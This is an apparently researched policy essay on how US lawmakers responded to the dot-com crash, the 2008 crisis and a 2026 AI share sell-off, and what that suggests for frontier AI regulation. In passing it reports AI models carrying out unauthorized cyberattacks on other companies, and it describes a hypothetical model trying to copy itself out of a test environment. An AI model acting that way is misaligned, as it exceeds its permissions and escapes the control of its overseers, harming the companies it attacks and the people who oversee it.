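The change of administration explains the reversal better. In 2000, the chairman, Robert Pitofsky, and two other Democrats, Sheila Anthony and Mozelle Thompson, had backed the request for a law. Bush replaced Pitofsky with Muris in 2001. The other four commissioners stayed, so the appointment turned a 3–2 majority for a law into a 3–2 majority against one. Government Technology reported that the two remaining Democrats objected. Anthony said in her *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (Anthony, 2001) that Muris had not made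 the case for abandoning the request, and that companies as a whole were still failing to regulate themselves.

The effect of September 11 is harder to judge. Muris gave his speech 23 days after the attacks, but he said that national security was outside the FTC's responsibilities and that he had spent four months on his plan, so most of that work must have come before the attacks. But Congress had turned to security, and that October it gave the government wider surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. A privacy bill might have struggled in that Congress even if Pitofsky had still been chairman and the Nasdaq had been at its peak.

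Some narrower rules did follow. In 2003, the do-not-call list opened and California passed a law requiring commercial websites to post privacy policies. That December, Congress passed a law that set rules for marketing emails and overrode many stricter state rules. AI companies want a roughly similar arrangement from Congress today, with federal rules that override stricter state ones.

### Broadband

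The FCC had more direct reason to think about the bust, because it regulated many of the companies that had collapsed. Rules dating from 1980 required large phone companies to offer the use of their lines separately, so that independent internet providers could reach customers over them.

Such a rule gives customers more choice but can discourage investment. Suppose a phone company spends $1,000 on a faster line to a house. If it sells internet service over the line for $40 a month, it recovers the money in 25 months, ignoring running costs. If it has to rent the line to a rival for $20 a month, it needs 50 months, so it may decide not to build the line.

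The FCC began loosening the rules in February 2002, when it proposed lighter regulation of phone companies' broadband. In March it ruled that cable internet was an "information service", which exempted it from the duties of a phone company. The Supreme Court upheld the cable ruling in June 2005, in the case that Welborn and Goldfarb (2005) explained to Congress in *Defining Cable Broadband Internet Access Service*. That August the FCC extended the exemption to phone companies' broadband, with a one-year transition for existing arrangements.

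Powell linked deregulation to recovery in his July 2002 statement. The telecom industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years, and owed close to $1 trillion by some estimates. He listed six steps toward recovery, including rooting out fraud and reforming regulation to encourage competition, investment and new networks.

On the day Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Ernest Hollings, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, told Powell that Congress was in a "fever" to strengthen regulation while the FCC was going in the other direction. Both were responding to the same crash, but Congress wanted to protect investors from dishonest companies, and the FCC wanted investors to come back and pay for broadband.

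By 2005 the Nasdaq had been recovering for almost three years, but the FCC still argued, in *Appropriate Framework for Broadband Access to the Internet over Wireline Facilities* (FCC, 2005), that lighter rules would encourage phone companies to invest in broadband. It also had reasons that did not depend on the bust. Customers in most areas could increasingly choose among several kinds of internet connection, and the FCC wanted to treat phone and cable companies alike. It had never made cable companies share their lines, even during the boom. And in 1996, four years before the crash, Congress had told the FCC to remove barriers to investment in advanced networks.

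Politics also mattered. Bush had made Powell FCC chairman in January 2001, and Hollings blamed the administration's general enthusiasm for deregulation. The FCC would probably have loosened many of these rules without a crash, though perhaps more slowly and against stronger opposition.

The crash had weakened the companies with the most to gain from the sharing rules. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which sold broadband over rented phone lines, all filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Light Reading's *Powell Peeves Competitive Carriers* (2002) reported that surviving small companies were angry with Powell for blaming the industry's troubles partly on too many competitors. The crash also hurt the large local phone companies, but they could still argue their case.

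Powell did want more regulation in one respect: he asked Congress for more power to protect the customers of bankrupt carriers. Phone companies had to give notice and wait at least 30 days before cutting off service, but this rule did not cover cable internet providers such as @Home, which had failed the year before. Hollings worried that the FCC's plans would also exempt phone companies' broadband. An agency trying to attract investment could thus give up powers it would need the next time a company failed.

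## What lawmakers did after the 2008 financial crisis

In 2008 Congress voted to rescue the banks less than three weeks after the financial crisis became acute, then took almost two years to regulate them. The 2008 crisis is a better precedent than the dot-com crash for an AI bust that turns into an economy-wide crisis. It is also a test case for frontier AI governance, because Congress considered a bill on climate change, another long-term danger, during the same recession, and the bill failed.

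### Rescue first

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. A day later the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company. The Bush administration then asked Congress for $700 billion to steady the rest of the financial system. On Monday, September 29, the House rejected the plan, 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 7%. That Friday the House passed a revised version, 263 to 171, and Bush signed it the same day.

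In 2008, as today, lawmakers in both parties opposed a bailout, but they blocked it for only four days. The revised bill included tax breaks and more insurance for bank deposits, though the fall in share prices probably changed more votes than the revisions did.

The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage investments but decided that buying shares in the banks would work faster. It put about $205 billion into some 700 banks, including the $125 billion for the nine largest. The main conditions were:

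- The bank paid the government 5% a year on the money for five years, and 9% after that.
- The government received warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15% of its investment.
- For three years, the bank needed permission to raise its dividend.
- The bank had to limit severance pay and some bonuses for its top executives.

A bank that received $10 billion owed $500 million a year and gave the government the right to buy $1.5 billion of its shares. The bank did not have to lend more or accept closer supervision. In February 2009 Congress tightened the limits on pay but also made early repayment easier, and by June ten large banks had permission to repay $68 billion. They had been subject to the conditions for less than eight months, and Congress took another thirteen months to finish writing new rules. An AI developer that accepted safety audits in exchange for a loan could likewise end the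 audits by repaying early, unless the agreement required them to continue after repayment.

The government set stricter terms for carmakers than for banks. In December 2008 a bill to lend carmakers money failed in the Senate, so Bush lent $17.4 billion from the bank fund to General Motors and Chrysler. Both companies had until February to show how they would survive, and were given targets for cutting their debts and labor costs. President Obama rejected both plans in March, pushed out General Motors' chief executive and gave Chrysler a month to agree on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat. General Motors and Chrysler both went through bankruptcy. The government put about $80 billion into the industry, owned 61% of General Motors for a time, and lost around $10 billion overall, though it made a profit on the banks.

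Chrysler's deal included an environmental condition. Fiat started with 20% of the company and could earn another 5% by building a car in the United States that got 40 miles per gallon, which it had done by early 2012. In May 2009, while General Motors was living on federal loans, ten carmakers also accepted a standard that would raise average fuel economy to 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. Congress had asked for 35 by 2020.

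Officials could impose such terms because they were willing to let a carmaker go bankrupt. After Lehman's collapse, they were afraid to let another large bank fail. They also wanted healthy banks to take the money, so that nobody could tell which banks were weak. An AI developer whose losses stayed within the industry would probably be in General Motors' position. If its debts threatened insurers and pension funds, it could bargain more like a bank.

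Ramzanali writes that the government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases through more than 20 programs that Congress created and through the Federal Reserve's own programs. Household wealth still fell by $17 trillion, or 26%, between 2007 and early 2009. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis argue in The American Prospect that the rescue kept Democrats from building a lasting majority like the one they built after 1933. That is hard to test because unemployment reached 10% in 2009, which would have hurt any governing party.

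### The Dodd-Frank Act

Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, 33 months after US share prices peaked in October 2007 and just over 22 months after Lehman failed. Measured from the market peak, Dodd-Frank took longer than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which came 29 months after the Nasdaq's peak. It looks faster only if the count starts at Lehman's bankruptcy, almost a year after share prices peaked.

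The timing of elections helped the bill pass. Lehman failed seven weeks before a presidential election that gave Democrats the White House and large majorities in Congress. The Senate passed the final bill 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favor. Less than four months after the signing, Democrats lost the House. If the bill had been delayed by half a year, it would probably have failed or been much weaker.

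| Part of the Act | What it was meant to do | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of large banks | Make banks with $50 billion or more in assets hold more capital and take regular stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe recession | Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 |
| Orderly liquidation | Let the government close a failing financial giant at its investors' expense | Regulators did not use it in the bank failures of 2023 |
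| Volcker rule | Stop banks from trading for their own profit | Took effect in July 2015; regulators later loosened it |
| Bankers' pay | Restrict bonuses that reward reckless risks | Regulators drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Police mortgages, credit cards and other loans | Opened in 2011; under attack ever since |

The Act also pushed most trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price, through central clearinghouses. Banks avoided some of these rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries, according to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018). John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, nevertheless thinks the Act addressed most of the critical gaps in US financial regulation.

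### Did a ready proposal win?

The consumer bureau is the standard example of an idea that was ready when a crisis came. In *Unsafe at Any Rate*, Warren pointed out that a family could refinance its home with a mortgage that had a one-in-five chance of leaving them homeless, though nobody could buy a toaster with the same chance of bursting into flames. Many agencies had some power over loans, but their main job was to keep banks sound. In 2005, more than half of subprime mortgages, the risky kind that later set off the crisis, came from companies with no federal supervision. Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modeled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which recalls dangerous household products.

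She was not optimistic in 2007. She wrote that bills against abusive lending never got out of committee because the industry had a powerful lobby and consumers had no lobby to match it.

The idea spread anyway. Warren had first shared a working paper with a research group at the Tobin Project, a nonprofit that connects scholars with policymakers. John Edwards, a Democratic presidential candidate, put the proposal in his platform, as Democracy's *A Proposal to Protect Your Wallet* noted. By March 2009, lawmakers had introduced bills in both chambers of Congress, according to the Tobin Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009). Obama proposed his own version that summer. By then Warren was leading the panel that oversaw the bank rescue for Congress, which gave her an official reason to keep talking about lenders.

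The agency that Congress created differed slightly from the one proposed in the article. It had a single director instead of a commission, and the Federal Reserve funded it so that Congress could not underfund it through the yearly budget. Car dealers won an exemption. The House dropped Obama's proposal to make lenders offer a simple, standard loan alongside their complicated ones.

A stricter proposal did not become law, even after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Katherine Porter, the law professor who later ran for the Senate in California, told the Tobin Project that the agency that approves medicines was a better model than the toaster regulator, which does not test or certify products before they go on sale. Porter wanted lenders to run trials of new loans and share the results with the government, which could then warn people about a loan's side effects or ban some of its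 terms. This is close to the premarket approval that Remmelt wants for AI models.

People remember the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the proposal for it succeeded, which makes it a flawed test of whether preparation works. Elizabeth Warren seemed to know this. The Washington Free Beacon's *We Got a Vast, Unaccountable, Unconstitutional Agency* (2017), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, quotes her as saying that of all the ideas published in policy journals, "not so many make it into law."

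The Volcker rule shows that an idea proposed after the crash could also become law. Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, proposed a version of it in January 2009, four months after Lehman failed, and Obama took it up a year later. Congress had time for new ideas because it passed its law 22 months after Lehman's failure. Coffee concedes that the trading banned by the rule did not cause the crisis, but defends the rule on the grounds that the next crash will come from somewhere unexpected.

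A proposal did not have to exist before the crisis to pass. Warren's head start probably mattered because it gave her time to design a new agency, which takes a lot of work, and gave her allies time to find sponsors. It also helped that her proposal was about mortgages, where the crisis had started.

### The retreat

Congress left much of the detail to regulators, and the rules on bankers' pay show how much could go wrong when regulators had to write them. The case for such rules was strong. In 2008 Citigroup lost $27.7 billion and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses, including more than $3 million each to 124 people. The Act required six agencies to ban pay plans that could cause serious losses. Their drafts would have made the largest banks withhold up to 60% of top executives' bonuses for up to four years, so that executives could still lose the money if their deals went bad.

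The banks objected to covering traders, who could move to hedge funds. Regulators conceded in the 2011 draft and let each bank's board decide which employees below the top executives could cause the bank a serious loss. They never adopted even that version. The 2016 draft was tougher in some respects but was unfinished when Obama left office, and the Trump administration shelved it.

Congress had begun to loosen financial rules much earlier. Less than two years after Dodd-Frank, large majorities of both parties passed the JOBS Act, which Obama signed in April 2012. It mostly relaxed older securities laws. A newly listed company with revenue under $1 billion could go without the auditor's check on its internal controls for up to five years, and could show regulators a draft prospectus privately before publishing it. Supporters said this would help young companies hire. Unemployment was still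 above 8%, so the weak economy left by the crisis was now an argument for looser rules.

The 2018 law, which also had some support from both parties, raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, freeing around two dozen banks from it. Coffee reports that almost everyone thought $50 billion was too low, but he noted that Countrywide, the largest subprime lender before the crisis, would have fallen into the range Congress was deregulating. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, failed with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the lighter approach after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

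The consumer bureau has fared worse. In 2017 President Trump put Mick Mulvaney, who had once called it a "sick, sad joke," in charge of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a president could fire the director at will, and in 2024 that the bureau's funding was constitutional. In 2025 the second Trump administration told staff to stop most of their work and tried to lay off nearly nine in ten of them, which led to a long court fight. Congress cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding by almost half. At the end of that year the bureau still existed in law but was doing little of what Warren had intended.

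Having a single director made it easier to reverse the bureau's policies. The commission in Warren's article might have changed course more slowly, although at the Federal Trade Commission one appointment reversed the policy on online privacy in 2001. Still, by its own estimate the bureau had won about $20 billion for consumers before 2025, and a law can do a lot of good in 14 years even if a later government guts it.

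### A climate bill in the same recession

The Waxman-Markey bill would have cut US greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It used cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The proposal was at least as ready as Warren's. Senators had been introducing versions since 2003, both presidential candidates had endorsed the idea in 2008, and some large companies had joined environmental groups in a coalition to support it.

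The House passed the bill in June 2009, 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, abandoned it on July 22, 2010, the day after Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act. The same Congress that passed a strict law on the danger that had just hurt people dropped a bill on a danger that lay mostly in the future.

One explanation is that people worry less about the environment when they are afraid for their jobs. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen tested this in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010). When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment." In national surveys, people in states with rising unemployment were less likely to think global warming was happening and less likely to support policies against it. In California, residents of counties where unemployment rose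 were less likely to name the environment as the most important issue.

These are correlations between places, and people in places that lost many jobs may have changed their minds for other reasons. A better test is to follow the same people over time. In 2011, researchers resurveyed 1,043 Americans who had first been surveyed in October 2008. They found little sign that those whose finances or local economies had suffered more had lost interest in climate policy or stopped believing in climate change. Belief had fallen where political cues had changed, which suggests that people were following politicians they trusted.

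That study has a limitation too. It compared people who suffered more in the recession with people who suffered less, so it would miss any rise in anxiety shared by the whole country. The first survey also took place a month after Lehman failed, when many people were already worried. In a British experiment, people reminded of their gloomy view of the national economy became less willing to support urgent climate policies, though no less likely to believe that humans were changing the climate. A recession may affect people's priorities more than their beliefs.

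Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, puts more weight on strategy. Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) compared the climate bill with Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010, during the same slump. The climate coalition bargained with companies, which were supposed to bring Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). It did much less to organize ordinary supporters. Conservative media and activists had been turning Republican voters against climate policy since about 2006, well before the recession, so there were few Republican votes left to win.

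The comparison with health reform is a good reason to doubt that the recession alone killed the bill, but it is imperfect. Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance, and a recession makes that problem more pressing. Skocpol also recognized that the slump helped the bill's opponents. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that she thought the coalition had underestimated how well opponents could stir up fears that the bill would eliminate jobs.

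Lobbying offers a third explanation. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tracked the bill's chances from day to day using a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would pass. If a company's shares tended to fall 1% when the bill's chances rose by 10 percentage points, for example, passage would presumably cost the company about 10% of its value. They compared these estimates with each company's lobbying spending and found that likely losers lobbied more effectively than likely winners, according to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. They calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The bill could therefore easily have failed even without lobbying.

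The recession probably hurt the climate bill by making "this will cost jobs" a more persuasive argument in the Senate, where the bill needed 60 votes and its sponsors could not find them. The administration still made some climate policy under existing laws, finishing its fuel standard for cars in April 2010 with the industry's consent.

After a bust, a bill on catastrophic AI risk would share some of the climate bill's problems, since lawmakers would have to address a future harm while voters were losing jobs. But it would have one advantage, which is that most voters would never notice the cost of auditing a few AI developers, whereas cap and trade would have raised energy prices for almost everyone.

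### Three centuries of crashes and rules

Several scholars have asked whether crashes generally lead to regulation. The historian Stuart Banner, whom Romano cites on the same point, argued in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997) that crashes had led to new securities rules. He was writing for a conference on whether computers would change how governments regulate share trading, and thought they would not. Neither the telegraph nor the telephone had led to new rules, even though traders were among the first to use both.

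Banner lists six periods of falling share prices in eighteenth-century England, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after five of them. This is because people have always suspected traders of cheating and of producing nothing useful. That suspicion doesn't become law while prices are rising because too many people are making money, but when prices fall, some of trading's defenders become critics.

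Banner admits that the pattern has exceptions, and the evidence comes only from England and the United States. The pattern also concerns rules for trading shares, which are a natural response to losing money on shares. By the same logic, a crash in AI shares should lead to rules about how AI companies raise money and describe their prospects. Nothing in Banner's history suggests that it would lead to rules about the technology itself.

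*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve," in which a burst of reform after a crisis gives way to weak rules, timid enforcement and finally partial repeal. Coffee explains this pattern using the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake, such as banks, organize better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, such as the public. A crisis briefly reverses this, because ambitious politicians then see a benefit in organizing the public themselves.

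Some reforms last much longer than others. Parliament's Bubble Act of 1720, which banned new joint-stock companies without official approval, stayed in force for about a century. The South Sea Company, whose shares had caused the bubble, supported the ban because it wanted less competition. The US laws of the 1930s survived mostly intact for about 50 years. Coffee suspects that they lasted because the crash of 1929 produced memorable villains whose misdeeds were the kind the new rules addressed. Few voters in 2018 had a view on the size threshold for bank stress tests, so banks could get it changed.

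After 2008, Europe passed and undid reforms more slowly than the United States. Coffee argues that this is because no single party or election can change the direction of the whole European Union. If this is right, the EU's AI Act may survive a change in political mood better than an American law would, though the Digital Omnibus has already postponed parts of it.

Coffee's evidence is mostly American, and his 2018 essay concentrates on five areas where he thought deregulation might have gone too far, so it is unsurprising that he finds a retreat. He thinks the retreat has "significantly crippled" the Act, though he stops short of calling it gutted. Other countries have had a milder version of the cycle. In Canada, enforcement of securities law rose after the crisis and then declined, according to researchers writing for the University of Oxford (2018), who used Ontario's regulator as a proxy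 for the country.

Romano sees the opposite danger, arguing in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress adopts badly fitting solutions in a crisis and then finds them very hard to repeal, so rules pile up from one crisis to the next. Dodd-Frank provides some evidence for both sides. Congress took eight years to change the $50 billion threshold, even though hardly anyone defended it, which supports Romano. But the rules on pay, which needed regulators to act, never came into force, which supports the other side. Provisions written into the law itself seem to be more durable than those that depend on an agency's later decisions.

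The broadest of these studies is *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper that covers ten booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble to the Spanish banking crisis, and includes the dot-com crash. In almost every case, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the bust. Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825, at the height of the next bubble. Voters also nearly always removed the party in power, and in Japan they ended 38 years of unbroken rule by one party.

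Dagher also used World Bank surveys of bank regulation from 2001 to 2011 to compare each country's rules with its earlier ones. Countries where the crisis cost the government more tightened their rules more. Voters' anger at paying for a rescue may be the reason, though Dagher does not treat this as proven. If so, an expensive and visible bailout of AI companies might lead to stricter regulation later, whereas covert help, such as a quiet delay of safety audits, would benefit the industry without angering anyone.

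Sweden fits the pattern least. It had a severe banking crisis in the early 1990s, but supervision had not weakened during the boom, and the new rules afterward were more modest. Dagher thinks low corruption and strong institutions may explain this. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) offers a possible reason that other countries loosen and then tighten regulation too much. In its model, capable politicians take risks with regulation to show voters how capable they are.

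Regulation is hard to measure, which limits what anyone can conclude from such comparisons. The budget of the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped growing in real terms during the dot-com boom and rose sharply after the crash, as the theory predicts. But Ireland's central bank spent more and more on staff during that country's boom, while the government openly promised to leave banks alone.

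The choice of cases is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI. Dagher picked ten of the most spectacular crises in history, and most of them involved banks, so they provide little evidence about a correction that doesn't cause banks to fail. The political pattern could also take a while to have an effect. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so if a bust came in 2027, voters might have to wait more than a year to replace a president who opposes most AI regulation, whereas in 2008 they waited seven weeks for an election.

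## What followed the AI share sell-offs of autumn 2026

Americans elected a Democratic Congress on November 3, 2026, two days before AI shares crashed, whereas the 2008 crash came before that year's election. By early December, Democrats were preparing bills on frontier AI, and President Trump had signed a law that makes it easier to supply data centers with power. Most of these measures were under way before the crash, so they are weak evidence of how lawmakers respond to one.

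### From October to the crash

Chinese AI shares had already fallen a long way by then. Baker reported a 40% drop in an index of Chinese AI and technology shares in an essay published the day before the US election.

In the United States, neocloud shares fell early. On October 14 the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus recount that CoreWeave's shares fell 17% around the same time and that its rivals Nebius and Iren had similar losses.

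On November 3 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters sided against data centers in all but one of 41 local ballot measures. The Dow rose 3% the next day, its biggest gain on the day after a midterm election in 44 years, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Oil prices had fallen more than 8%, and investors apparently expected fewer policy surprises with power split between the parties. But Vistra, which sells electricity, fell 14%; Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell 13%; and Nvidia fell 3%.

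The selling then spread to Asia overnight. South Korea's main index lost more than 5%, and trading there stopped several times. By early Thursday afternoon in New York, the Nasdaq was down 5.2% and the S&P 500 3.8%. An index of chip companies had fallen as much as 11% during the day and was heading for its worst loss since March 2020. AMD and Micron each lost roughly 15%, and Nvidia almost 9%. In total, US shares had lost about $3 trillion in value.

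The loss was large but a modest share of the market. Bivens estimates that people spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. At that rate, a lasting loss of $3 trillion would reduce consumption by $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of GDP. Four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose that Thursday, so investors were moving money out of technology more than selling out of shares altogether.

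Shares in Europe and Asia fell again on Friday, while Nasdaq futures pointed to a small recovery. CoreWeave's shares rebounded the following week. On November 12 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct but returned within two weeks. His departure gave investors a reason to sell Nvidia shares that had nothing to do with AI spending or regulation, which makes later price movements harder to interpret.

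Anthropic's share sale on November 19, two weeks after the crash, was a better test of investors' mood. They were still financing AI developers but had become more careful about price. The company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion it had hoped for. Its shares fell below the offering price within days.

### A crash without a bust

For chipmakers, November 5 was a crash. The S&P 500's fall that day was too small to count even as a correction.

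On the evidence available by early December, the sell-offs were not a bust. The big cloud companies issued record spending forecasts with their third-quarter results in October, at about the time neocloud shares were falling. But those forecasts predate November 5. The companies normally update their plans when they report year-end results around the end of January, and a cut then would change this conclusion.

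Voters could also slow construction. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned data center capacity is in states that back a pause, and another estimate that local opposition threatens half of all proposed additions. If those projects stall, investment may fall even if investors are still willing to fund them.

The analyst Paul Kedrosky thinks political opposition to new data centers could keep AI companies from overbuilding. In MacCarthy and Klaus's example, the industry plans 1,000 new data centers but can support only 100. Opposition that blocks some of the other 900 prevents losses. A bust could still follow, but it would be milder because companies would have borrowed less for buildings that nobody needed.

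Most of Remmelt's expectations therefore remained untested that autumn, because the four biggest builders had enough money and were spending at a record rate.

### Did the prospect of regulation cause the fall?

Trump blamed the Democrats for the crash on the day it happened. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history, because AI shares had already fallen in October, before anyone had voted. They think investors had mostly realized that the industry was building too much. According to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), investors worried both that the new Congress would slow AI development and that the spending on AI would not pay off.

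Wednesday's share prices fit a fear of limits on data center construction. Vertiv loses a possible sale whenever a town blocks a data center. The big technology companies that pay for data centers save the cost of the building, and if their rivals can't build either, the data centers they already own become more valuable. Shares in some of these companies rose that day. A fear of strict safety rules would probably have hurt them too, since they also develop or invest in frontier models. In Gioino's account, investors worried that new Democratic governors would pause data centers, which is different from auditing models.

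Thursday's fall was too broad for that explanation alone. Qualcomm and Arm each lost about 11% after weaker earnings in the technology sector, and the rout had begun in Asia before New York opened. The October losses also support MacCarthy and Klaus's account, though not decisively, because investors may have expected a Democratic victory weeks before the vote. But CoreWeave's bonds fell along with its shares, which suggests that lenders doubted whether the company could repay its debt.

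Overbuilding and politics can also reinforce each other. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion at 10% interest to build a data center, and the county delays it for a year. The company owes $1 billion in interest for that year and collects no rent. The same delay would only inconvenience a company that had paid in cash and had other buildings to use. Most likely, debt and doubtful returns had made AI shares fragile, and the election was one of several things that set off the selling in November.

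This makes 2026 harder to use as a precedent. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, the law will have followed a crash, as laws did in 2002 and 2010, but the prospect of the law may have helped cause the crash. Trump's reaction also suggests that when shares fall just after advocates of regulation win an election, their opponents can blame them for the losses.

### What the public wanted before the crash

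Voters had turned against the industry before November 5. In October, 71% of Americans told pollsters they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). A Reuters poll published the same month found that most voters wanted new AI rules and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the technology's risks seriously enough.

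Politicians were already under pressure from voters in June, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that by mid-September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but unlikely to do it quickly.

The later polls are less useful. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who works on AI policy in the House, cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*), but those voters answered two days before the crash. Around the start of December, Transformer published a poll under a headline saying that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Pollsters hadn't asked that question in October, so the answers can't show whether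 losing money changed anyone's mind.

Pollsters could test whether the crash raised support for safety rules by repeating the October questions and comparing shareholders with people who own no shares. If support had risen mainly among shareholders, the crash would be a plausible cause. For now, the polls show that a majority already wanted regulation while the market was still high, so the crash could have added little to that demand.

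### The order of events in Washington

The dates of the main federal measures point the same way.

| Measure | Before November 5 | After November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic AI risk | Introduced in the summer | A sponsor announces a tougher version on December 1 |
| Easier rules for some data center debt | Regulators announce them in August | – |
| Permitting law | Introduced in September | Passes both chambers; Trump signs it on December 3 |
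| Trump's opposition to strict AI rules | Promises on September 29 never to "stifle" AI | Repeats the point on November 19 |
| Federal response to AI security incidents | Officials warn developers in October to report them or face consequences | Officials propose limits on liability on November 12 |

Only the response to security incidents clearly changed direction after the crash. Even there, officials gave a reason unrelated to share prices.

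The Trump administration had also moved a little toward oversight before the crash. At the end of September, after AI models broke into other companies' systems, Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He also signed an accord with Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company and Meta that endorsed outside audits and precautions against biological, chemical and cyber threats. Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding," according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

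In mid-October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent tests, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). They were worried about cyberattacks by frontier models. A policy window may therefore have been opening in September because of security breaches.

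### Bills for the new Congress

The day after the crash, Reuters reported that Democrats planned bills for January that would protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers, require independent tests of advanced AI models, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. The election explains the timing, since Democrats will control the committees that decide which bills get a hearing.

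Trahan's proposal is the most relevant to frontier AI. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer with requirements for safety and transparency. Her update would go much further:

- Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies.
- Developers would have to report near misses as well as critical incidents. If a model tried to copy itself out of a test environment and failed, for example, that would presumably count as a near miss.
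- If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific corrections or pause the model.

California's law includes no power to pause a model. Trahan attributes the tougher text to months of comments and new risks, including AI that improves itself. She also writes that the earlier requirements had felt like the best anyone could hope for from a Republican Congress. These reasons are enough to explain why she is asking for more, even without the crash.

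Other Democrats have different priorities. On the day of the crash, Chuck Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, named electricity costs as a priority. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans a single "mega" bill on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast reported on December 3. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promises rules that still encourage innovation. Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police the industry.

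These plans could compete for the same committee time and Republican votes. Democrats were split before the crash. In June a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft, and the party was already divided over whether to seek a compromise or sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Trump is a bigger obstacle. He has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to protect state AI laws is a poor guide to whether they would, because giving a federal agency the power to pause a model is much harder to win votes for.

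Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto money for the military. Trahan recalls that the White House itself tried and failed to add the ban on state laws to a defense bill.

Ed Mills, who follows policy at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a law is much more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome a veto. In the same Reuters report, lawmakers and advocates talked about winning support if AI systems caused real harm. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) likewise begins with models that carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Democrats seem to be preparing more for a harmful AI incident than for a market crash.

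### The permitting law

Within a month of the crash, Congress passed one major law that affects AI, and it mostly loosened rules. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and many other projects. It narrows environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit.

The Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the bill on November 9, according to *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises* (Crosby and Sims, 2026), and passed it ten days later, 62 to 33. The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, with 46 Democrats in favor. If those 46 had voted no, the bill would have failed, 203 to 222. Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

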